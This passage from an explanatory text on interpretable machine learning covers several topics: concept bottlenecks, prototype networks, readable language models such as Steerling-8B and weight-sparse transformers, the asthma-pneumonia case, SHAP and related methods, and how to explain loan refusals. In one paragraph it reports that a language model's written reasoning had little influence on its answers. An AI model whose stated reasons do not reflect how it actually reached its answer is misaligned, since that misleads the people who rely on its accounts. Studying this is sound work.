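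Another remedy is to give the leftover information a separate channel, often called a residual, so that it is less likely to be encoded in the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier method that penalizes overlap between the residual and the named channel. But if the residual is free to learn anything, the model may rely mostly on it for predictions. When Barbiero and colleagues added an unrestricted residual to a small language model, changing a concept had only about a third as much effect on the output as in a model without one. An officer's corrections would then have little effect, even if the concept scores were accurate.

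### Prototype networks

Some things are easier to show than to name. A birdwatcher may point at a photograph and say that the head looks like that of another bird. Chen and colleagues (2019) built a network on this idea in *This Looks Like That*. It works as follows:

1. A neural network divides the photograph into a coarse grid and describes each cell by a list of numbers.
2. The model stores several prototypes for each species. Each is a list of numbers taken from a part of a real training image, such as one bird's head.
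3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest cell in the new photograph and turns the distance between them into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up to give a total for each species.

A user can compare the matching parts side by side and check the sum. The last step is as easy to read as a risk score, and nobody has to label concepts. But the explanation depends on the third step, which treats two parts as similar when the network's internal numbers for them are close. Those numbers may not reflect what a person notices.

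In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) changed the pixels of a bird photograph too slightly for people to see, and got a prototype of a head to match the bird's belly. They also compressed some of the training images, which hardly altered their appearance, and the similarity scores then depended partly on whether an image had been compressed. A user who saw two heads side by side would have assumed that the heads were the reason for the match.

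The first test used changes designed to fool the network, which are unlikely to occur by accident. The second test is more worrying for ordinary use, because hospitals and websites compress images differently. It revealed the same kind of fault as the metal tokens did on the chest X-rays. The display can also mislead because each cell's numbers usually depend on a much larger area of the photograph than the box on the screen, so the background may have contributed to what looks like a match between two beaks.

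Prototypes are more dependable when people choose and order them. Barbiero and colleagues returned to the model that had made the most mistakes about redness, gave it example pictures sorted from pale to deep red, and matched each new picture to the nearest example. This put every pair in the right order without retraining. The network had already recorded the shade of red, and the errors seem to have arisen when it turned that information into an answer.

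### Language models built to be read

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. It has to handle any subject, so a list of five concepts is not enough. Another option is to ask the model for its reasons. Barbiero and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning along with its answers and measured how much the answers depended on that reasoning. On a scale where 0 means complete dependence and 1 means none, the results were consistently above 0.8. This gives little reason to treat such text as a description of the model's calculation, although the measure covers only the effect of very small changes and they tested only one model.

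Three projects have instead built readability into training. Sun and colleagues (2025) put a concept layer into existing models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. The company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B with such a layer from the start, as Madsen and colleagues describe. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, named no concepts at all and simplified the network's wiring. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and its weights are the numbers it learns.)

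| | Concept Bottleneck LLMs | Steerling-8B | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint during training | Some units must match concept labels; a penalty keeps those concepts out of the other units | Predictions pass through labelled concepts and a remainder, which penalties keep small | Most weights must be exactly zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models |
| Size | About 8 billion weights for the version that writes text | About 8 billion weights | At most tens of millions of non-zero weights |
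| What became readable | A few topics or sentiments for each dataset | The contributions of up to 33,732 named concepts to each token | The full mechanism behind a few simple Python tasks |
| Main measure | Whether changing a concept changes the text as intended | Ratings of concept names by people; automatic scores for the model | Connections in the smallest part of the network that can do a task |
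| Reported cost | Little accuracy lost on narrow datasets | Average benchmark results within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times the computing power | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of an ordinary model of equal ability |

The concepts in the first project came from ChatGPT and suited particular datasets. For news stories, they were categories such as sport and business. These categories are enough to sort articles or steer a text towards a topic, but Madsen and colleagues rightly object that such a list is far too narrow for a general language model.

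### Steerling-8B and its 33,732 concepts

To get a broader list, Guide Labs used a language model to tag 44 million short passages from web pages, academic writing, mathematics and computer code. This produced 14 million different tags. Software grouped tags with similar meanings, discarded incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates. The company then trained a smaller model to label all of its training text with the resulting concepts.

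For each possible next token y, Steerling's score is

score(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts don't account for. The sum is exact, as in an additive model. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept and see the text change. Training also involved hiding tokens and predicting them, so the model has experience of missing words. This makes it more reasonable to test a word's influence by hiding it, because the altered text resembles what the model saw in training.

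An exact sum is useful only if the concepts are named correctly. Guide Labs showed nine people word lists for 100 concepts, each made up of words unusually common in passages with that concept. Typically three people judged each list. Of the 303 responses, 55% rated the words as forming a recognisable idea, 27% as borderline and 17% as incoherent or noisy. In a second round, people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. They rated Guide Labs' names about as highly as names written by other people, or higher, and much higher than deliberately wrong ones.

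These results are encouraging for the list of concepts, but the word lists came from labelled passages, not from Steerling's own calculations. So the study can't show that the part of the network called "state elections" responds only to state elections. The labels are also imperfect. On passages held out of the labelling model's training, another language model rated the relevance of the chosen concepts at 2.94 out of 5 on average, and Guide Labs counted 2 or above as acceptable.

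Even if the names were correct, a reader would have too many concepts to take in. Barbiero and colleagues examined Steerling separately and found that around 500 of its named concepts, or 1.5% of the list, accounted for nearly all of the dependence they measured for one token. When they kept just the 16 most active concepts, the model's predictions got worse. They also left out about 101,000 other concepts that Steerling learned without labels or names, so the figure of 500 doesn't include the complete model's reliance on them.

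The rival models had more training, so it is unclear how much of the 10% benchmark gap comes from the concept layer. Guide Labs has better evidence on how concepts affect performance from training smaller models with and without them at several levels of computing power. It reports a small performance penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased, while its measures of interpretability improved. The company sells the approach and ran these tests itself, so independent replication would be very valuable.

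### Fewer connections

In an ordinary transformer, almost every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and one unit may take part in many unrelated tasks. Gao and colleagues limit these connections. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. Each unit ends up with only a few connections, which makes the network less able to spread one idea across many units.

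They trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it, fixing every other unit at its average value. These sets, or circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling just the units in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model was using them.

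One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections. In the first layer, one unit detects a quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, a component that carries information forward from earlier in the text, finds the mark and copies its type to the end, and the model produces the matching mark.

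Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, rather than counting them. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unfamiliar error is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible diagram would be.

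They studied three tasks in this detail, and each took a researcher about a day. They chose tasks that looked simple, but the bracket circuit was still much less tidy than the first, with 283 connections between its six main channels and the rest of the network. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights and reports that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones, far more than in ordinary models.

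Gao and colleagues think the cost makes it infeasible to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) to be sparse. They suggest building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and looking for mechanisms that larger models share. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at every layer. By altering the "quote type" signal in a sparse model, they could make the ordinary model choose the wrong quotation mark. If this works on harder tasks, people could use a sparse model to study an ordinary one, but they would then be explaining a black box rather than replacing it.

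### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero and colleagues try to derive designs like these from a common set of principles. Their theory, the Standard Interpretable Model, starts with a user who has a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and makes three demands of the model:

- **Concept alignment.** The model and the user must mean the same thing by each concept. If an officer thinks that one letter describes a more serious illness than another, the model's score must be higher for the first. The exact scores don't matter.
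- **Dependence on concepts.** If a change to the input leaves every concept the same, it must leave the prediction the same. Correcting the spelling in a letter shouldn't alter the risk.
- **A manageable formula.** The model must combine concepts in a way the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, even if each condition is clear.

The design of weight-sparse transformers does not guarantee that they meet any of these demands, because it restricts how the network calculates but not what its parts mean. Concept bottlenecks with a simple f meet the second and third demands.

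A developer can enforce a demand in two ways. One is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever the model violates it:

prediction error + λ₁ × (pairs in the wrong order) + λ₂ × (dependence on anything but the concepts) + λ₃ × (departure from the chosen formula).

A training penalty works with any network but does not guarantee that the model will meet the requirement on new inputs. The alternative is a model structure that cannot violate the requirement. For example, if f takes only the concepts as input, it cannot depend directly on spelling, however it is trained. The lender had the same choice and could have penalised the model for predicting lower risk as missed payments increased, but it used a monotonic constraint to rule this out.

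In a small artificial experiment, Barbiero and colleagues applied the second penalty at one point. The network's predictions followed the concept near that point but not elsewhere. When the rule was built into the network's structure, the predictions followed the concept everywhere. This gives the lender a reason to build rules into the structure wherever possible. The first demand is harder to meet, and it matters because a structure that guarantees dependence on "illness" is of limited use if the illness score measures something else. None of the existing methods that Barbiero and colleagues surveyed builds this demand into the structure. They all assume it is met, encourage it with a penalty or repair it after training.

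### Is the accuracy trade-off an artefact?

Barbiero and colleagues' own mathematics limits their boldest claim, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Concepts are calculated from the input, so they can't contain more information about the outcome than the input does. If they leave out something useful, a model that uses only concepts must lose accuracy.

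The proposed solution is to add a second part:

prediction = F(c(x)) + r(x).

F is a readable model that uses only the concepts, while the residual, r, can use everything. F is trained as if r did not exist, and r then learns to correct F's errors without affecting F. Users can switch r off to recover the readable model. Ideally, changing a concept changes the prediction by the same amount with or without r.

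This is better than letting the two parts compete, but the whole prediction still isn't readable, because the model gets its accuracy and its interpretability from different parts. Suppose F gives the applicant with the hospital letter a total of −1.9, a risk of 13%, and r adds −0.6. The total falls to −2.5 and the risk to 7.6%, so the lender approves the loan. The decision depended on r, and nobody can say what in the letter produced the −0.6. Correcting the spelling might also change r, which would break the second demand.

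The experiments show how much a model's performance may depend on its unreadable part, the residual. Barbiero and colleagues trained five small language models on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They compared the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that follow. The model that used only concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of the ordinary black box. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and among the readable models, their own design came closest to the black box. When they switched off its residual, its perplexity rose to roughly that of the concepts-only model.

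The paper's summary says the new models "match" ordinary ones, which is a stronger claim than closing most of the gap. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the ordinary model had 4.2 million parameters and the new one had 6.0 million. A longer list of concepts might have helped the readable part, but it would have given readers more to follow.

Scale is the larger problem. Steerling-8B is more than 1,000 times the size of these models, and Guide Labs compared it with open models of similar size rather than with frontier models. Predicting the next word of a children's story is also very different from the programming and research for which people use frontier models. Barbiero and colleagues say that they were not trying to set records, and their results support the narrower claim that careful design can reduce the performance lost to interpretability and keep a readable model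 intact inside a larger one. The results don't show that this loss disappears, and no experiment described here tests the claim on a frontier model.

The lender can use its letters without settling this. It can have a language model suggest values for a few concepts, such as illness and job loss, and show the officer the sentence each suggestion is based on. The officer confirms or corrects the values, which then go into the additive model as yes-or-no inputs. The language model remains a black box, but a person has checked everything it contributes, and officers already know how to read the rest of the calculation.

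## Examining the trained model

The lender now has an additive model with six inputs and a good test result. A model can test well despite having learned a bad rule, as happened with the X-ray models, so somebody has to look at what this one has learned before officers use it.

### An order for the inspection

1. Read the structure. List every input, pair term and constraint in the finished model and compare the list with what officers and the compliance team approved.
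2. Compare each input's effect with what officers expected before training.
3. Change an input by a fixed amount and see whether the change affects some groups more than others.
4. Study the worst errors.
5. Repair what is wrong and test again.

The lender should look for the model's faults using its training records, with predictions from cross-validation, so that no model predicts a case it was trained on. If it uses the 2,000 test records to find faults and then repairs the model, it can no longer use those records to test the repaired model fairly. It should save some loans for the retest or wait for newer ones.

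For the second step, the lender's (invented) notes might look like this:

| Input | Officers' expectation | Curve | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Risk rises | Rises throughout | None |
| Income | Risk falls | Falls, but is also low where income is missing | Find out why it is missing |
| Years in present job | Risk falls | Jumps up at exactly two years | Ask what happens at two years |

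An officer may remember that the lender used to require a guarantor from anyone with less than two years in their job. That would explain why those borrowers defaulted less often than borrowers who had been in their jobs slightly longer.

In an additive model without pair terms, going from no missed payments to one adds the same 1.2 to everyone's log-odds, but the effect on decisions can still vary between groups. It turns an approval into a refusal only for people whose risk was between about 2.9% and 9.1%. If 60% of applicants under 30 are in that range and 35% of older applicants are, a clerk who mistakenly records one missed payment instead of none is more likely to cause a refusal when the applicant is under 30. In a black-box model, the change in log-odds can also differ between groups, and a large difference needs explaining.

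The worst errors include defaulters whom the model rated as very low risk. One such case is weak evidence of a flaw in the model, because about 30 of every 1,000 people with a true risk of 3% will default. The lender should compare these defaulters with people who had similar predicted risks and repaid. If 12 of 40 such defaulters (30%) had no recorded income, compared with 4% of those who repaid, the lender is probably filling in missing incomes badly.

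### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known fault of this kind, which comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, and on one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

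Another method in the project produced readable rules, and one of them gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death. According to Caruana's summary of the AAAS talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors whom the developers consulted considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule was accurate for patients who had received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept patients with asthma alive.

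The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. It knew of ways to correct the asthma problem, but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing one weight. Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the pattern too, because a less accurate method had found it, but nobody showed this, and the team had no easy way to check.

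Two decades later, they trained an additive model with ten pair terms on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. The asthma curve again showed a lower risk, and this time anyone who looked at the charts could see it.

The charts also revealed problems that the original team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients, perhaps also because such patients received earlier or more intensive care. The chart for heart rate had an odd shape because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero both when a patient's heart rate was normal and when they hadn't measured it.

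The jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 and the fall above 100 on the age curve were harder to interpret. To see which of these might be due to chance, Caruana and colleagues retrained the model on 100 random samples of the data and plotted how much the curve varied. It varied little around 67, so that jump may be real, perhaps caused by changes in people's activity or insurance when they retired. Above 100 there were very few patients and the curve varied widely, so they suspect the fall is not real.

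In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which he says almost always come from human decisions or policies. He also points out that the unrepaired pneumonia model is a good one for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, because patients with asthma do fare better. The model is dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

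### Editing the curve or changing the data

There are several ways to repair the asthma rule, each with a drawback:

| Repair | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Remove the asthma input and retrain | Related inputs, such as wheezing, may take over the pattern |
| Remove patients with asthma and retrain | The model has no evidence about them |
| Relabel patients with asthma as deaths and retrain | The label now confuses intensive care with death |
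| Set asthma's contribution to zero after training | The predicted risk is probably still too low |
| Redraw the contribution above zero | Somebody has to choose a number without data to support it |

Editing the model after training can leave less of the effect of intensive care in related inputs, such as wheezing, than removing the asthma input beforehand. This is because the asthma input can account for most of that effect during training. Setting its contribution to zero afterward doesn't change the other curves. The editor should still check them, because overlapping inputs may have shared the effect.

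Accuracy on old records can't show which repair is best, because those records contain the misleading pattern and a corrected model will usually score worse on them. Justifying the edit requires knowing why the patients with asthma survived. This also makes editing risky, since someone with a mistaken theory could dismiss a real loss of accuracy as the expected result of a correction.

The lender has the better option of adding guarantors as an input to address its two-year jump, as with the odd result for missed household payments. It can do this because it knows about guarantors before it decides. The hospital can't do the same with intensive care, which comes after the decision.

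Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool that lets people redraw an additive model's curves and see the effect on a sample of cases. Working with a physician, they edited the same pneumonia model. They set asthma's contribution to zero and raised the risk for patients over 100 to that of slightly younger ones. The second change lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. But among the 28 people in the sample whom it affected, who were disproportionately women, the model now wrongly predicted two deaths. An editor should therefore measure the effect on the people whose predictions change, because an average over everyone will hide it.

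The type of edit matters too. In a model for sepsis in children, the predicted risk fluctuated as breathing rate rose above normal. Replacing the curve with a straight line would have removed the fluctuations but also a flat stretch typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need treatment for sepsis. The team instead made the smallest changes that stopped the risk from falling. The physicians who made these edits belonged to the research team, and the paper reports no results for patients.

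Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists, four of them in finance, edit a loan model. The model's predicted chance of repayment rose as debts went from zero to 3% of income. Five participants found this plausible, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five flattened that part of the curve anyway. One said that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience, and the other didn't want to penalise people for having no debt. A third would have consulted finance experts, and a fourth kept the rise. Another worry was that anyone editing a model could add whatever relationship they wanted.

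For each edit, the lender should therefore require a written reason and approval from an officer and the auditor, and should keep the old version. The editor should be able to say how the records came to be misleading, or which policy the lender is choosing to apply, and not just that the curve looks odd. For every repaired fault, developers can add an automated check that it hasn't returned.

### Methods for models that people can't read

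The additive model's curves are the model itself, so the lender can inspect the model by reading them. The lender needs separate methods to inspect the competing black box or a vendor's model.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's performance depends on an input. The lender scores the black box on held-out records, shuffles the debts column so that each applicant has somebody else's debts, and scores it again without retraining. If net benefit falls from 0.044 to 0.029 (invented figures), the importance of debts is 0.015. Averaging over several shuffles reduces the effect of chance. The result doesn't show whether debts raise or lower the risk. An input that matters only for self-employed applicants will also get a low importance, because the measure averages over everyone.

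Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with an input. Write f for the model and zᵢ for everything about applicant i except the input being studied. For each value v, the lender gives every applicant that value and averages the n predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(v, zᵢ).

A partial dependence plot treats an input as if it could change while all the others stayed the same. Setting everyone's debts to zero creates applicants who owe nothing but make large monthly repayments, and the model's predictions for such people may be meaningless. Averaging the predictions can also cancel out real effects. In the earlier payday example, the risk was 5% when instalments matched paydays and 15% when they didn't. The partial dependence curve for paydays is flat at 10%, although the model relies heavily on them.

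Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most impossible applicants by making only small changes:

1. Divide the range of debts into narrow intervals, such as 40% to 45% of income.
2. For each applicant in an interval, predict the risk with debts at the top of the interval and again with debts at the bottom, leaving everything else as it is.
3. Average the differences within the interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest, then shift the curve so that its average is zero.

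Each interval describes only the people in it. If debts affect renters and homeowners differently, and the mix of the two changes between intervals, the joined curve may not describe any one person.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory to divide one prediction among the inputs. Suppose a black box uses missed payments and debts to predict risk, and gives an applicant 30%, against an average of 10%. With her missed payments fixed and debts drawn from the records, her predicted risk averages 18%. With her debts fixed and missed payments drawn from the records, it averages 14%.

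| Order in which the facts become known | Credit to missed payments | Credit to debts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, then debts | 10% to 18%: +8 points | 18% to 30%: +12 points |
| Debts, then missed payments | 14% to 30%: +16 points | 10% to 14%: +4 points |
| Average | +12 points | +8 points |

The credits always add up to the difference from the average prediction, here 20 points. In general, write v(S) for the average prediction when only the inputs in set S are known. Input j's credit is the average, over all possible orders, of

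v(S with j added) − v(S),

where S contains the inputs that come before j. With 20 inputs there are over a million possible sets, so software uses shortcuts or samples.

SHAP also requires choosing how to fill in the unknown inputs. The marginal version draws them from all records, which can create combinations of inputs that no applicant could have. The conditional version draws them from applicants who share the known inputs, which can attribute part of a prediction to an input the model never uses.

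Partial dependence, ALE and marginal SHAP all reproduce the curves of an additive model without pair terms on the log-odds scale, apart from a shift up or down. So the lender would learn nothing new by applying them to its model.

### One fact recorded twice

Suppose x₁ is an applicant's debts according to the application form and x₂ is the same figure from a credit file. On every record the two are equal. Two models predict some outcome from them:

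- Model A: 3x₁
- Model B: 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

The models agree whenever x₁ = x₂, so no test on these records can tell them apart. Suppose both inputs have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the true outcome is 3x₁ plus random noise. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 2, the methods give:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 6 | 6 |
| Permutation importance (rise in average squared error) | x₁: 18; x₂: 0 | x₁: 4.5; x₂: 4.5 |
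| Slope of partial dependence and ALE curves | x₁: 3; x₂: 0 | x₁: 1.5; x₂: 1.5 |
| Marginal SHAP | x₁: 6; x₂: 0 | x₁: 3; x₂: 3 |
| Conditional SHAP | x₁: 3; x₂: 3 | x₁: 3; x₂: 3 |

Permutation importance is especially misleading here. Each copy in Model B has half the weight that x₁ has in Model A, but appears only a quarter as important because the error is squared. A developer who removed every input with an importance below 5 would delete both copies and lose all the information about debts. Shuffling the two columns together gives an importance of 18 in either model, so the lender should test overlapping inputs as a group.

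Conditional SHAP gives x₂ half the credit for Model A's predictions, even though the model doesn't use x₂. That may be acceptable if the goal is to find which facts help to predict the outcome, but it would be wrong in a refusal letter, which has to give the facts the model used.

The choice of model starts to matter when the two sources disagree. For an applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, Model A predicts 6 and Model B predicts 3. Marginal SHAP correctly shows that the models work differently, but it can't show which prediction is right.

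### Testing explanations by turning them into predictors

If an explanation describes how a black box uses its inputs, one should be able to reconstruct the black box's predictions from the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer tested this on 13 real and nine synthetic datasets, with four kinds of black box. They read each input's effect from the explanation, added the effects without fitting any weights, and compared the totals with the black box's predictions on unseen data.

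Selbæk and Hammer tested partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the black box's predictions around one case. Because SHAP and LIME explain single cases, they averaged the credits of cases with similar values to make curves. In the table, a score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse. For the last column, they shuffled the values within each curve, which should destroy the explanation.

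| Method | Score on real data | Score after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 |
| ALE | 0.71 | −0.74 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 |

LIME's low score partly reflects effects that are too small. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled the curves to fit, its score rose to 0.76.

SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets. Partial dependence was slightly better on all five synthetic datasets with independent inputs, by an average of 0.005. This fits the researchers' mathematics, because with independent inputs the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible summary with one curve per input. They conclude that the ranking depends on whether inputs are related. This is plausible, but the real and synthetic datasets also differ in other ways. They also excluded a real dataset on which partial dependence had failed badly for one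 model.

Selbæk and Hammer then used deliberately damaged explanations to test six measures of explanation quality. A sound measure should rate the intact version higher. Their own measure did so 97% of the time, and an established one called faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time. Complexity and sparseness, which reward explanations that concentrate credit on a few inputs, did so only 32% and 35% of the time, so they usually rated the damaged version higher. Another measure, infidelity, worked well when the damage was heavy random noise but rated shuffled curves above intact ones about two times in three. If a vendor advertises "sparse" explanations, the lender shouldn't take that as evidence that they are correct.

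Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's case for interpretable models. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.895 for the predictor built from SHAP. They argue that a user could keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what the additive model would have shown. But they attribute the black box's advantage to interactions. The user's explanation would therefore cover only what an additive model could have handled, leaving out the interactions that justified using a black box.

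*InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests that SHAP explanations can generally be trusted on a dataset if an additive model matches the black box's accuracy there, and that people should be wary of them if it can't. An additive model seems to match the black box on the lender's data, but in that case the lender can simply use the additive model.

### What data scientists overlook

Even a correct chart helps only if its reader notices the problems it shows. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model with its charts, and five had boosted trees with SHAP charts. The researchers had altered the data to introduce common problems, then asked questions designed to bring them out.

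| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 | 10 |
| Explanations of 20 errors were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in as 38 for some high earners | 4 |
| Two inputs recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

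The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Even so, participants typically noticed two or three of the six problems, and they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the software because it was popular.

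In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did, but were about as likely to consider it ready for use. People given the additive model read their charts more accurately than those given SHAP and found the task less demanding. However, several of the researchers had helped develop the additive software, and the survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves.

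Experience may change how people use these tools. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied 23 data scientists and found that curiosity motivated novices, while experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency. The lender could have an experienced analyst and a newcomer inspect the model separately, then compare notes.

### Faults that nobody suspects

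The asthma rule was easy to question because it contradicted what people already knew. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) tests the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. The researchers added artificial clues to training images and confirmed that the trained models relied on them. They then tried three kinds of explanation: highlighting influential parts of an image, measuring the model's response to named concepts, and finding the training images that most affected a prediction.

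The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know about the clue in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Highlighting also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a clue when it didn't. These were image models, and a table with six named inputs has far fewer places to check for faults. But the lender could still miss a pattern that looks reasonable.

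How much an inspection can rule out depends on the fault and the model:

| Possible fault | Reading the additive model | Post-hoc charts of a black box |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls as missed payments rise | Can rule it out, if the reader also checks the pair terms | Can miss it when it affects only some applicants |
| An input stands in for the deleted branch code | Cannot rule it out | Cannot rule it out |
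| A believable curve is the result of an old lending policy | Cannot rule it out | Cannot rule it out |
| The label measures the wrong thing | Cannot rule it out | Cannot rule it out |
| New applicants differ from past ones | Cannot rule it out | Cannot rule it out |

The lender's requirement page already includes a test in which outside analysts look for planted faults. The results of Kaur and colleagues suggest that the pass mark of four analysts out of five will be hard to reach unless the faults are obvious. The lender should also plant some subtle ones, such as a category under two names or gaps filled with a suspicious value, because experienced people missed faults like these.

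## Writing explanations for the people who use the model

After inspecting and repairing its model, the lender has to explain individual decisions to people who took no part in building it. An additive model makes part of this easy, because its list of contributions fully accounts for each prediction. But a refused applicant can do little with "+0.9 in log-odds", so the lender still has to decide which parts of the calculation she needs and how to word them.

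### How people choose an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. He finds that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. Suppose our applicant asks why the lender refused her but approved her sister. The answer is the missed payment if her sister has the same debts but missed no payments, and the debts if her sister also missed a payment but owes very little. *Explaining Explanations in AI* adds that such explanations are simpler to produce than an account of the whole model, because they concern a single case.

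People also select one or two causes from many, and their choices follow patterns. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger than oxygen in the air, because oxygen is present at every launch. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about a man who died in a car crash and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to mention his route if it was unusual, and his departure time if he had left early. Other studies found that people favour recent events, actions that somebody could control and behaviour that breaks a social norm.

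A letter also has to be selective, so the lender can apply these findings by naming a few facts and putting the unusual ones first. But the same habits can mislead. If a model used age, an explanation limited to what the applicant controls would leave age out. People also prefer explanations based on stable, inherent traits to those based on outside events, so an officer who reads "missed a payment" may think of carelessness before a hospital stay. Miller also reports that people find statistics unsatisfying without a cause, which may tempt the lender to supply causes that it can't establish from the model.

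### Which form answers which question

The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Question | For our applicant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | What counted against me? | One missed payment; debts at 45% of income | May not show what would change the result |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have had to be different? | No missed payments in the past year | Can hide facts that nobody can change |
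| Similar cases | What happened to people like her? | Of 40 similar borrowers, nine defaulted | Somebody must define "similar"; may expose other customers |
| Chart of one input's effect | How does risk change with debts? | A curve that rises with debts | Assumes everything else stays the same |
| Uncertainty and scope | How far can I rely on this? | Retrained versions of the model give 17% to 30% | Easy to ignore |
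| Tool for trying other inputs | What if the debts were lower? | An officer enters 30% and sees the new risk | Can reveal the whole model |

Developers can combine these forms. *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (Zytek, 2025) presents an interface with separate pages for viewing similar cases, comparing cases and experimenting with changes.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) popularised the second form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him because he earned £30,000 and would have offered him the loan if he had earned £45,000. They argue that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and that people can do all of this without knowing how the model works inside.

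Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that main reasons and counterfactual explanations look alike but serve different purposes. Main reasons justify the decision, and the applicant deserves to know them even if she can't change them. A counterfactual explanation gives her practical guidance. A lender that gave only counterfactuals could refuse people largely because of their age but mention only their debts in the explanation.

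Choosing the main reasons takes judgement even with a readable model. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who only just passed. Compared with the average of all applicants, our applicant's debts contribute +0.9 and the missed payment +0.7, so debts come first. If people who only just pass average +0.2 for debts and −0.4 for missed payments, the applicant differs from them by 0.7 and 1.1, so the missed payment comes first. Barocas and colleagues want decision makers to disclose which method they use.

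### What would have changed the refusal

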